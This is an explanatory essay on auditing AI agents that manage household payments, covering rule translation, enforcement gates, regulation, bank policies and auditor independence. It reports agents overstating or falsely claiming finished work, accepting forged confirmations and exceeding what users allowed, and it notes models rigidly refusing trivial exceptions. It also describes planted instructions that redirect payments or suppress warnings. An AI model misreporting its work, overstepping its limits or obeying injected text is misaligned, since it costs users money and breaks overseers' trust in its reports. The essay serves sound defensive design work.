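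A hybrid's characteristic error is to faithfully enforce a mistranslated rule. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a translator may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text or misstate a condition. Suppose the model applies R1's floor to the household's total cash instead of to checking. A transfer from checking to savings doesn't change the total, so the engine would let the executor empty the checking account. A smaller mistake, such as writing "above $8,000" instead of "at least $8,000", would block April's $800 transfer, which leaves exactly $8,000 in checking after the premium.

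Language models are known to add extra information when they process financial instructions. *Can Large Language Models Effectively Process and Execute Financial Trading Instructions?* (2024) tested models, now old, that turned incomplete trading orders into structured records. The best models always asked about missing details, but extra fields appeared at rates of 76% to 92%.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) gives more recent figures, though not from finance, based on 714 sentences from documents about health records, course registration and conference management. For each sentence, a model filled in a fixed template (who may or may not do what, to which resource, under which condition), and a program converted the templates into rules. In the researchers' own blind marking, 95.7% of the results were faithful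 to the sentence. Of the 31 errors, 18 recorded a permission or duty as a statement of what belongs to what, seven gave a duty the wrong trigger, and four dropped a condition. In *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025), rules that a model extracted from longer policy documents came close to strong human baselines.

The rule engine that Habib and colleagues used gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. But it can't evaluate conditions, so a simple export turned 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) into unconditional ones. For the household, "pay the builder after the inspection" would become permission to pay the builder at any time. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving such permissions out of the engine and having other software check the condition.

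Structural tests of a rule rarely find errors in its meaning. In earlier work, researchers deliberately widened 120 permissions, for example from a patient's medical identifier to the whole record, and structural tests caught 11 of them. Habib and colleagues turned each rule back into English and asked the same model, in a separate call, whether the original sentence stated that rule. Together with a few simple rule checks, this method sent 10.5% of sentences to a person and found 26 of the 31 errors.

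An account holder with only five rules can review every translation. But restating a rule in English may keep its ambiguity, so the software should also present a concrete case. For R2, it could display the message "You have already moved $1,900 today. Should I check with you before moving another $1,900?"

### Two transfers of $1,900

Suppose the executor moves $1,900 from savings to an investment account in the morning and proposes the same transfer in the afternoon. R2 requires asking the user before moving more than $2,000. Each transfer is below that amount, but together they total $3,800.

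Fixed code gives whichever answer its author chose. If it checks each transfer separately, it has to treat both alike because the calls are identical. Kang and colleagues prove that when the same call should get different verdicts after different histories, a check that receives only the call must get at least one of them wrong. In their formula, the extra error is the average variance in the probability that a call complies, across histories that lead to the same call. This error is zero only when the history doesn't affect that probability.

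A cumulative version requires the household's approval whenever *a* + *S* > 2,000, where *S* is the amount moved in the previous 24 hours. A rolling window is safer than a calendar day, which would let the executor send $1,900 shortly before midnight and $1,900 shortly after. Transfers spread over several weeks could still total more than $2,000 without triggering the check.

A model judge with access to the history might detect the pattern, but it might also accept an explanation that these are two separate investments. Asking the household whether the $2,000 applies to each transfer or to the day's total would settle the matter for good. Until the household answers, the auditor can follow the stricter reading and ask before the second transfer.

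### A bill that breaks the floor

A $1,600 bill is due today, and paying it would take checking from $9,500 to $7,900. A rule engine blocks the payment because of R1, and the household has no competing rule about paying on time. Adding one would create a conflict that the engine could resolve only if the rules were ranked by priority.

Using a model as the judge may not make a check more flexible. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the same dilemmas to 303 people and 13 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has set a limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% would buy it, while the models overwhelmingly refused. People became stricter as the breach grew, whereas the models tended to refuse regardless of its size. Newer models may be less rigid, but flexibility is also a risk in an auditor,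 because a judge that allows a $100 breach today might allow a $500 one next month.

The household may not need an exception. If the auditor reports that the payment is $100 too large, the planner can first move $100 from savings, so that paying the bill leaves exactly $8,000. If that transfer would arrive too late, the software should let the household choose whether to pay now and go $100 below the floor, or pay late.

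### An approved payee with new bank details

A household receives an invoice in the name of a builder on its approved list, but with a new account number. Code that compares names allows the payment, even if a fraudster has taken over the builder's email and put in their own account, while code that compares account numbers also blocks payments to builders who really have changed banks. The household's records can't distinguish fraud from a real change of bank because they don't show who owns the new account.

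A model judge can read the email that explains the change, but a fraudster may have written that email. Kang and colleagues tested a similar deception by falsely claiming that a supervisor had approved requests the airline's policy ruled out. Before the false claim was added, the system with a model judge handled all 24 such tasks correctly in every trial. The claim reduced this to 87.5% of the tasks, compared with 75% for the system without a judge.

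Here, code should compare the full account details and refer any change to the account holder. The email may have fooled the account holder too, so the referral should show the old and new account numbers and suggest phoning the builder on a number the household already had.

### An index fund with 7% in one company

Suppose the household later keeps 60% of its investments in an index fund, and the fund holds 7% of its assets in one company. Another 2% of the household's investments is in that company's shares. Its exposure to the company is

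2% + (60% × 7%) = 6.2%,

which is above R4's limit of 5%. Code that counts only direct holdings finds 2% and allows the position. Code that treats the fund as a single company finds 60% and blocks it, as it would almost any substantial fund holding. To get 6.2%, the code needs the fund's current list of holdings.

Bank supervisors face a larger version of this problem. *VADAOrchestra* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank with exposures of 16.375% of its capital to one company and 14.375% to another, both under the 25% limit. The same fund controls both companies, so the combined exposure is 30.75%. A language model started the investigation into ownership and wrote the rule for combining the exposures, and a logic engine did the calculation. The calculation is dependable, but the investigation started only because the model identified the two companies'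 profiles as similar.

A model judge working alone might treat index funds as diversified and allow the purchase, or rely on outdated fund holdings from its training data. The household needs to say whether R4 covers shares inside funds. If it does, price changes could also push the exposure above 5% with no proposed action for the auditor to check.

### "Nothing risky"

R5 doesn't specify anything that code can calculate. A stock fund is risky for money that the household needs in June 2028 because its price may be low then. With a five-year deposit, the household might not be able to withdraw the money in time.

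Formal logic alone doesn't settle what a rule's vague terms mean. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a system that translates a policy into logical rules, but these depend on terms such as "harmful request", so something still has to judge which requests are harmful. A rule to "block if risky" would likewise need something to judge what is risky.

A model can judge actions by its own idea of risk, but evidence from software development suggests that it needs a fuller description of each rule. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026), whose company makes a policy engine for such agents, tested 24 models on synthetic tool calls. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight leading models caught 85% to 90% of hazards but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples raised one model's detection rate from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the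 share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Three strong models kept most of the benefit when Beno described the same boundaries in prose instead, so the extra detail seems to matter more than the format.

That detail has to come from the household, because people differ on what an agent may do without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to play shoppers and decide whether an agent should buy an item automatically, confirm first or not buy it. The participants often disagreed with each other, and most answers were "confirm first". The 16 models tested tended to go further than the people allowed, even when a model had reported that important product information was missing. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of 79%. That might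 be good enough to decide when to ask a question, but not to release $60,000. What the program learned about clothes also did not carry over to hotels, so the household would have to answer questions about investments specifically.

Hong and colleagues suggest replacing a vague rule with a narrower one. R5 could become "keep the deposit money in insured savings accounts or government bills that mature before June 2028, and ask about anything else." Code can apply this with a list of accounts and maturity dates. This will sometimes prompt a question about a safe product that isn't on the list, which the household can then add.

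## What happens after a verdict: blocking, human approval and legal responsibility

The second premise in the case for an auditor was that its verdict determines whether the action goes ahead. This depends less on the auditor's judgement than on who holds the bank password and what the bank will accept.

### Allow, flag, block and refer

| Verdict | What the gate does | Example for the household |
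|---|---|---|
| Allow | sends the payment | $1,000 to savings, leaving $8,500 in checking |
| Flag | sends the payment and records a warning | an electricity bill 40% higher than last month's |
| Block | discards the payment | $1,800 to savings, leaving $7,700 in checking |
| Refer | holds the payment until a person answers | $2,500 to the builder, which R2 requires asking about |

A flag is much weaker than a block, because an instant payment has already gone by the time somebody reads the warning. A flag suits a bill that looks odd but breaks no rule. A referral to the household needs a deadline, and the payment should lapse if the household hasn't approved it by then. The software should warn the household before a held bill becomes late.

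Some auditors cannot block a payment. They write an opinion, such as "this transfer would break R1", and the executor decides what to do. An executor that misunderstood R1 may dismiss the warning for the same reason. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) also describes a "shadow mode", in which software records its verdicts without enforcing them. This is a sensible way to find out how many good payments a new check would stop, but the check won't block any bad ones until somebody turns enforcement on.

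### What makes a check binding

Every way of moving money has to pass through the gate. This principle, known in computer security as complete mediation, is decades older than language models. Without it, an executor whose tool call fails might open a browser and make the same transfer on the bank's website. It might also set up a standing order, which would pay every month with no further check.

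The executor must have no bank credentials of its own, because if it had the household's password, it could bypass the gate. The gate, or a payment service behind it, should keep the password or access token and use it only for payments that have passed.

The bank also has to receive exactly what the auditor approved. Suppose the auditor approves a $1,000 transfer to savings, and the executor then changes the account number, or gets no reply from the bank and sends the transfer again. The approval covers neither the new account nor the second transfer. Each approval should therefore specify the amount, both accounts, the date and a unique payment number, and it should work only once.

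Finally, if the auditor crashes, the gate has to block the payment, which engineers call failing closed. A gate that waits ten seconds for a verdict and then sends the payment anyway fails open, and this will happen most often when the auditor is overloaded. However, failing closed could make the mortgage payment late if the auditor is down all day. To avoid this, the household could schedule its essential bills directly with the bank. Only payments the household has set up itself would then bypass the gate.

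### When the balance changes after the check

A gate can meet all four conditions and still let through a transfer that breaks R1:

| Time | Event | Checking balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The auditor approves a $1,200 transfer to savings, which would leave $8,300 | $9,500 |
| 10:02 | A $1,000 card charge posts | $8,500 |
| 10:05 | The transfer leaves | $7,300 |

The auditor subtracted correctly, and the bank received the transfer the auditor had approved. But the balance changed after the auditor checked it, so the transfer left the checking account $700 below the floor. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

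Reading the available balance instead of the current one accounts for a card purchase that was already pending at 10:00, but not one made at 10:01. Checking again just before sending shortens the gap from five minutes to perhaps a second, which is enough for most households. Another option is to attach the balance to the approval, so that the approval lapses if the balance changes. Even a $5 coffee would then cancel a valid transfer, but a second check takes almost no time.

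Only the bank can close the gap completely, by checking the floor as it deducts the money. If the bank doesn't do this, the household can keep a margin above the floor. Had the auditor treated the floor as $9,000, it would have blocked this transfer at 10:00, but another $1,000 would have sat idle.

### Faramesh

Two designs from 2026 put the decision to act in separate software, outside the agents' reasoning. One is Faramesh, which Fatmi's company, Faramesh Labs, develops. Its central rule is

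Exec(*A*) ⟺ *B*(*A*, *P*, *S*) = PERMIT,

where *A* is the proposed action, *P* the policy and *S* the current state of the system, such as budgets and earlier approvals. The action runs if, and only if, the function *B* returns "permit". The other possible results are "defer", which waits for a person's approval, and "deny".

Faramesh first rewrites the agent's proposal in a standard form, without the agent's explanation, so "Move $1,000 to savings" and a tool call with the same content should come out identical. Faramesh then computes a hash of the action, a short code that changes if any detail changes. If the verdict is "permit", it issues a signed approval containing this hash, the policy version and a hash of the system's state. The payment tool rejects any request without a matching approval.

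This addresses the 10:05 transfer, provided the recorded state includes the balance and the bank reports the card charge promptly. Discarding the executor's explanation also prevents it from influencing the check. But the check has no access to what the customer agreed to in conversation, a limitation that also hurt the compiled guards in the airline tests.

Fatmi tested the software on a single desktop-class computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. None of the attempts to bypass the controls succeeded: 10,000 tried to call a tool directly, 10,000 tried to reuse an old approval for a new request and 50,000 tried to act under an outdated policy. A million duplicate requests, sent by 64 processes at once, produced no double execution. All 200 simulated timeouts and emergency stops ended in "deny" or "defer".

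Fatmi reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. By the paper's definition, it would mean that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose.

A bigger limitation is that the tools in the test were built to require Faramesh's approval. A real bank's systems aren't, and the paper assumes that whatever carries out the action follows the verdict. At an ordinary bank, the household would have to keep its credentials where only Faramesh could use them. The protection against duplicates also depends on the standard form including a date or payment number. Without one, June's $1,000 transfer to savings would have the same fingerprint as May's.

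### The five-plane architecture

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) has one part of the system decide whether an agent's action is allowed and four others enforce the decision. The deciding part, called the reasoning plane, is a policy engine separate from the agents' own reasoning. The other four are the network, identity, endpoint (the machine on which the agent runs) and data planes, which use security systems a company already has. To block a payment, the identity plane could withhold the bank token while the network plane closes the connection to the bank. An action goes ahead only if every plane involved does its part.

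The design also limits the authority one agent can pass to another. An agent can do only what every person and agent above it allows. If the household lets the planner move up to $2,000, and the planner lets the executor make transfers only to savings, the executor can move up to $2,000, and only to savings. It can't move more by claiming that the planner approved a larger amount, because the planner can't approve more than the household allows.

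The policy engine keeps a record of what happened earlier in a session, so it could treat the second $1,900 transfer of the day differently from the first. It can also intervene at seven points between the formation of a plan and the writing of the final record. It can allow, deny, pause, modify, defer or roll back an action, escalate it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions.

For the household, "modify" would reduce April's $1,000 transfer to $800, and the gate should then check the new version as a fresh proposal. "Escalate" is the natural choice for the $60,000 house payment. "Roll back" is of little use once a final payment has gone.

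Tallam measured only the core of the policy engine, which made each decision in under ten microseconds. He argues for the design's main guarantees without formally proving them, and leaves testing with live agents to others. The two papers make a good case that a separate check can be fast and consistent. Neither paper shows that such a check reduces losses, and neither design would have found the missed insurance premium, because neither checks whether the policy and the data are correct.

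### Referring a payment to a person

How much a referral protects the household depends on what the person still does. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes five human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who monitors the results while AI acts within agreed limits. The approver, the role just before the observer, authorises actions that AI has prepared. R2 makes the household an approver above $2,000 and an observer below it.

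An approver needs to see the payment amount, the recipient's account number, the balance that would remain and the rule that triggered the approval request. The executor's summary is a poor substitute because it may repeat the executor's mistake. Too many requests also do harm, because people who approve agents' work all day tend to do it too quickly.

Referral also makes the timing problem worse, because the gap between check and payment grows from minutes to however long the household takes to respond. In Fatmi's design, the software evaluates a deferred action again after the person has approved it. The household's approval then satisfies R2, but the transfer still has to pass R1 on the new balance.

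### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A warning that doesn't block trading may not prevent a large loss, as happened at Knight Capital with ordinary trading software that used no language models. Knight was a US brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

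In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete and never retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

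From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the router with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and, with no working counter, kept sending smaller orders long after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

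Senior staff noticed the positions growing soon after the opening. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

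In the terms used for agents, the 97 emails were flags and the $2 million limit was a rule that no gate enforced. Knight checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, so Knight sent orders it had not checked. An auditor that reviews only the plan can likewise miss errors introduced when the executor carries it out.

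The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. The 97 emails could also have prevented it if a procedure had required someone to act on them.

### Who has to control the check

Knight's case was the first that the SEC brought under its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), and the firm paid $12 million to settle it, according to SEC (2013). The rule requires brokers with direct access to US markets to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight had not met the certification requirement, because its chief executive had stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

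The rule also requires the broker to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a limited exception when the customer is itself a registered broker. A customer's auditor agent therefore can't replace the broker's check. If the household's software buys shares, the order should go through both checks. The broker looks for mistaken or unaffordable orders, but it doesn't know about R4, the household's 5% limit on any one company, so only the household's auditor can apply that limit.

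European Union rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are similar. Investment firms must check orders before they reach a market and be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for meeting the rules.

Regulators have so far applied the same principle to AI agents without writing separate rules. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA executive Ruppert, reports that brokers have begun to explore agents that execute trades. It lists risks that include agents acting without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended. FINRA's existing rules continue to apply. In October 2026, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", and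 he wants identifiable people to answer for the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system, whether the firm built it or bought it. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. A company that supplies such agents can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider, because payment services and financial advice may need authorisation whoever offers them. Poultney (2026), in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*, reports a similar joint statement from four leading UK regulators.

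Identifying who is responsible is easier than showing what went wrong. Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms rely more on outside suppliers. The review concludes that Britain's regime for holding senior managers personally responsible still applies, but that firms and regulators have yet to work out how it will operate with more autonomous systems.

According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, which left no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged. At such a firm, an auditor agent's "refer" verdict would have nobody to receive it. The FCA also wants human oversight to be more than box-ticking.

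Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Most firms have therefore not yet reached the hardest cases. The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses, which could eventually produce a record, currently lacking, of bad payments that a check stopped just in time.

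### Who bears the household's loss

A regulator can hold a bank responsible for the bank's own agents, but banks' new terms put the risk on the customer when the customer brings the agent. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples. Under Chase's agreement from January 1, 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's terms, effective November 24, 2026, treat every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor the agent.

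The word "authorised" matters because US federal protection covers unauthorised transfers. Suppose the household's auditor wrongly allows its executor to pay $4,000 to a fraudster. Under terms like these, the household has authorised the payment. R2 required the software to ask first, but the bank never agreed to the five rules.

The law is less settled than the contracts. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated that customer authorisation and liability may need legal clarification when software carries out a transaction. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* likewise describes responsibility for an agent's unintended payment as unresolved. Until courts or regulators decide, the household would be wise to assume that it will bear the loss from any error its auditor misses.

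### What banks allowed in late 2026

For many US households, the question of liability may not arise yet, because their bank won't let an outside agent pay anyone. Several large firms announced or tightened their limits in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse:

| Firm | Outside agents that act in an account | What the firm allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | not allowed | reading data through approved connectors such as Plaid |
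| Charles Schwab | blocked when they try to log in | a connection for balances and research, in development |
| Citigroup | may not log in or make transactions | limited reading through approved connectors |
| Bank of America | restricted | liability rules for agents' payments, in development |
| Wells Fargo | no outright block | use at the customer's own risk |

Morgan Stanley also blocks outside agents from its platforms, according to NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents*, a syndicated news report. Schwab's planned connection will use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the standard doesn't make a connection read-only. Schwab sets that limit through permissions, so it could later allow small transfers without replacing the connection.

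Reports of misbehaving agents offer little evidence so far. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* summarises an Axios story, based on unnamed sources, in which some agents contacted bank call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions. The story did not establish that anybody lost money, and Morgan Stanley told Axios it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm didn't have to block many agents.

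Apart from those incidents, the banks argue that an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer. It has the same permissions and limits, and its actions aren't recorded separately. A fraudster could then redirect a payment by planting instructions in an email or web page. Such an agent is an executor that holds the credentials itself, and the bank can't tell whether an auditor checks its actions beforehand. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account.

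Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. The $8,000 that R1 keeps in checking would earn $8 a year at the lower rate and $264 to $400 at the higher ones. An agent that moved idle cash every day would deprive banks of cheap deposits they use to fund loans. National Law Review cites one estimate of that cost, $47 billion a year.

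The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. The bank had earlier moved to charge Plaid and similar companies for access to customer data. It may be reluctant to admit competitors because it has its own tool for moving cash.

Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear that deposits are at risk "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). He may underestimate how many never get round to it.

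Both motives would lead to the same policy for now, so the October announcements can't show which one is behind it. What the banks offer next will be better evidence. A bank worried mainly about security could give each outside agent its own credential, a low daily limit and a list of approved payees, and check every payment itself. JPMorgan has given no date for allowing agents to act directly.

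Some AI companies also don't let their products make payments. In November 2026, Anthropic began testing a personal finance feature for US subscribers to its Claude chatbot, which reads their accounts through Plaid. Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* quotes the company as saying that the feature "can't move, manage or invest your money". It can read up to two years of transactions, long enough to include the annual insurance premium that a three-month search missed. It could help the household decide that April's transfer should be $800, but the household would have to log in to the bank and send the money itself.

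## What makes an auditor independent, and what shared errors cost

Suppose the household's bank did accept the software, and every payment had to pass the auditor. The third premise in the case for an auditor is that it catches errors the executor misses. That would depend on how independent the two agents are.

### Three axes

Accountants treat independence as a matter of people and money. An auditor must be free of interests and relationships that could compromise its opinion, and it either passes this test or fails. An AI auditor can pass and still run on the same model as the agent it reviews. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade independence from 0 to 3 on three separate axes:

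| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited agent | Who could have altered its evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent or its operators review themselves | the same model, prompts and tools | the agent, which wrote the report itself |
| 1 | a second team in the same reporting line | tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | the company that runs the system and keeps its logs |
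| 2 | an outside organisation that the audited firm pays | at most a cloud provider | nobody, once the record has been signed and an outsider has witnessed it |
| 3 | a body that a third party appoints and pays | no learned component and no source of data | nobody, even beforehand, because protected hardware produced the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness is enough to let a fault through. If a regulator appoints an auditor that runs on the audited agent's model and reads only that agent's own reports, the overall grade is 0. When a supplier won't disclose which model an agent uses, the auditor can score at most 1 for shared components.

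Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote the scale mainly for audits that review an agent's past work, but the same questions apply to an auditor that screens payments. If a household buys its planner, executor and auditor as one product, the auditor probably scores 0 for control, since one company runs all three.

### Three auditors that look independent

Many systems use the same model as executor and auditor, with one prompt for making the transfer and another for finding broken rules. The audit can catch a slip, such as an account number that the executor never compared with the approved list, but it is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. If the model takes "moving" money in R2 to exclude paying bills, it will probably do so under either prompt, and the system will pay a $2,500 bill without asking the household.

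*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for security testing, makes the same argument about detectors. If two independent checks each raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless cases, and a case is flagged only when both raise an alarm, only 1% of harmless cases are flagged. Two prompts to one model lose that benefit because they tend to fail on the same inputs, and the survey calls them "one detector with extra latency". It recommends that the second check use another provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. An auditor that is just a second prompt to the same model scores 0 for shared components on the scale above.

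Changing the model doesn't help if both agents read the same wrong data. Suppose a price feed is a day old and gives $40 for a share that now costs $50. The executor proposes a purchase that would bring the household's holding to 22 shares, in a portfolio worth $20,000 at correct prices. At $40, the shares make up about 4.4% of the portfolio, within R4's limit of 5%. At $50, they make up 5.5%. Two models from different companies will both do the division correctly and allow the purchase. The auditor scores only 1 for shared components, because the feed is one of its tools.

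An auditor made of fixed code will repeat an error in the feed if it reads the same feed as the agent it checks. As with the missed insurance premium, the remedy is a second source, such as another price feed or the insurer's renewal notice. The auditor and the executor can also share an error because the person who wrote the check and the person who configured the executor misunderstood the rule in the same way. A list of components would not reveal this kind of error.

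An auditor might instead run on a different model, with its own data sources, but receive only the executor's summary: "Pay $6,000 to the builder, an approved payee." If the account number has changed, the summary doesn't show it. This auditor could score 2 for shared components, but it scores 0 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. Faramesh avoids this problem by checking the tool call itself.

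### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Agents often report work they haven't done. In tests for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), they left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Most of those incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model) ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The runs with false claims were more likely to miss defects planted by the researchers. An auditor agent can overclaim too, so a claim like "I checked all twelve statements" needs to be checked against a log of which statements it opened.

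*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make ordinary tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text reported that they had finished in almost every altered run, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and stopped without checking the order's status. A payment agent could accept a false confirmation in the same way.

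Some false reports come from real work that didn't achieve its purpose. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so nothing changed for the user. Overstated success of this kind accounted for 69.3% of the misleading claims in the study. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of user reports of failed delegation involved an agent that misstated what it had done.

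A better test is whether records written by different systems agree. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues approvals has none covering that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the email disproves the firm's claim. For the household, the corresponding records are the executor's log, the gate's list of approvals and the bank statement. The bank statement is the most useful for finding unreported payments, because no agent writes it.

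Signing a log protects its entries, but as Zhao points out, a signature can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. It can't make a partial record complete either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company whose tool stopped reading web pages at about 8.4 million bytes. In 74 cases the tool had recorded exactly that many bytes, so a valid signature might have covered only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. A signed copy of the household's last three months of payments would then at least be labelled as covering only three months.

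### The chance that both agents miss

Some situations invite a mistake, such as a transfer that looks affordable until a bill arrives. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the share of these situations in which the executor misses the problem and proposes a payment that breaks a rule. Let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the share in which the auditor would miss it. If the two err independently, both miss with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>. To allow for shared errors, let *r* be the error correlation, which statisticians define as

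*r* = (P(both miss) − *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)).

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + *r*√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)).

If each agent misses 10% of the problems, the square root equals 0.09:

| Error correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of the executor's mistakes that the auditor stops |
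|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column is *c*, the share of rule-breaking payments that the auditor stops, from the earlier test of whether an auditor pays for itself. The auditor has a 10% miss rate in all three rows, yet its value ranges from high to nothing. A supplier that tests its auditor on planted errors measures *p*<sub>B</sub>, but to learn *c* it has to test the auditor on mistakes that the executor really makes.

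An auditor can also be useless when its errors correlate only moderately with the executor's. If the executor misses 10% and the auditor misses 30%, the auditor could repeat every one of the executor's mistakes and the correlation would still be only 0.51, the highest value possible with those miss rates.

### Why more auditors of the same kind don't help much

Engineers who design safety systems have long separated failures with a shared cause from failures that happen to coincide. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same model to AI auditors. With probability *g*, a shared cause makes every agent of one kind miss the problem. Otherwise each agent misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *k* agents miss is

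*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose each agent misses 10% of problems, and half of those misses have a shared cause. Then *g* is 5% and *q* is about 5.3%, and 5.26% of problems get past both the executor and one auditor. A second auditor of the same kind lowers this to 5.01%, but more auditors can't bring it below 5%, because they reduce only the misses that have no shared cause. If a single auditor also missed 10% of problems, but independently of the executor, 1% would get past both.

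A related formula gives the number of independent reviewers that *n* equally correlated reviewers are worth:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

When *r* is 0.5, three auditors are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and even a thousand to less than two. In systems that take a majority vote among copies of one model, a 10–0 vote is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

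### The procurement agent and the 5.9% figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply these ideas to an imaginary agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports mismatches. They ask how well two audits would catch four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Internal audit team using the same model family and the provider's logs | Outside firm using another vendor's model, fixed rules and protected records |
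|---|---|---|
| A supplier's note contains instructions that make the agent suppress a warning | might catch it, but tends to miss what the agent missed | might catch it, almost independently |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | might catch it, but tends to miss what the agent missed | catches it with a fixed rule |
| An operator rewrites the list of exceptions | can't detect it | detects the change |
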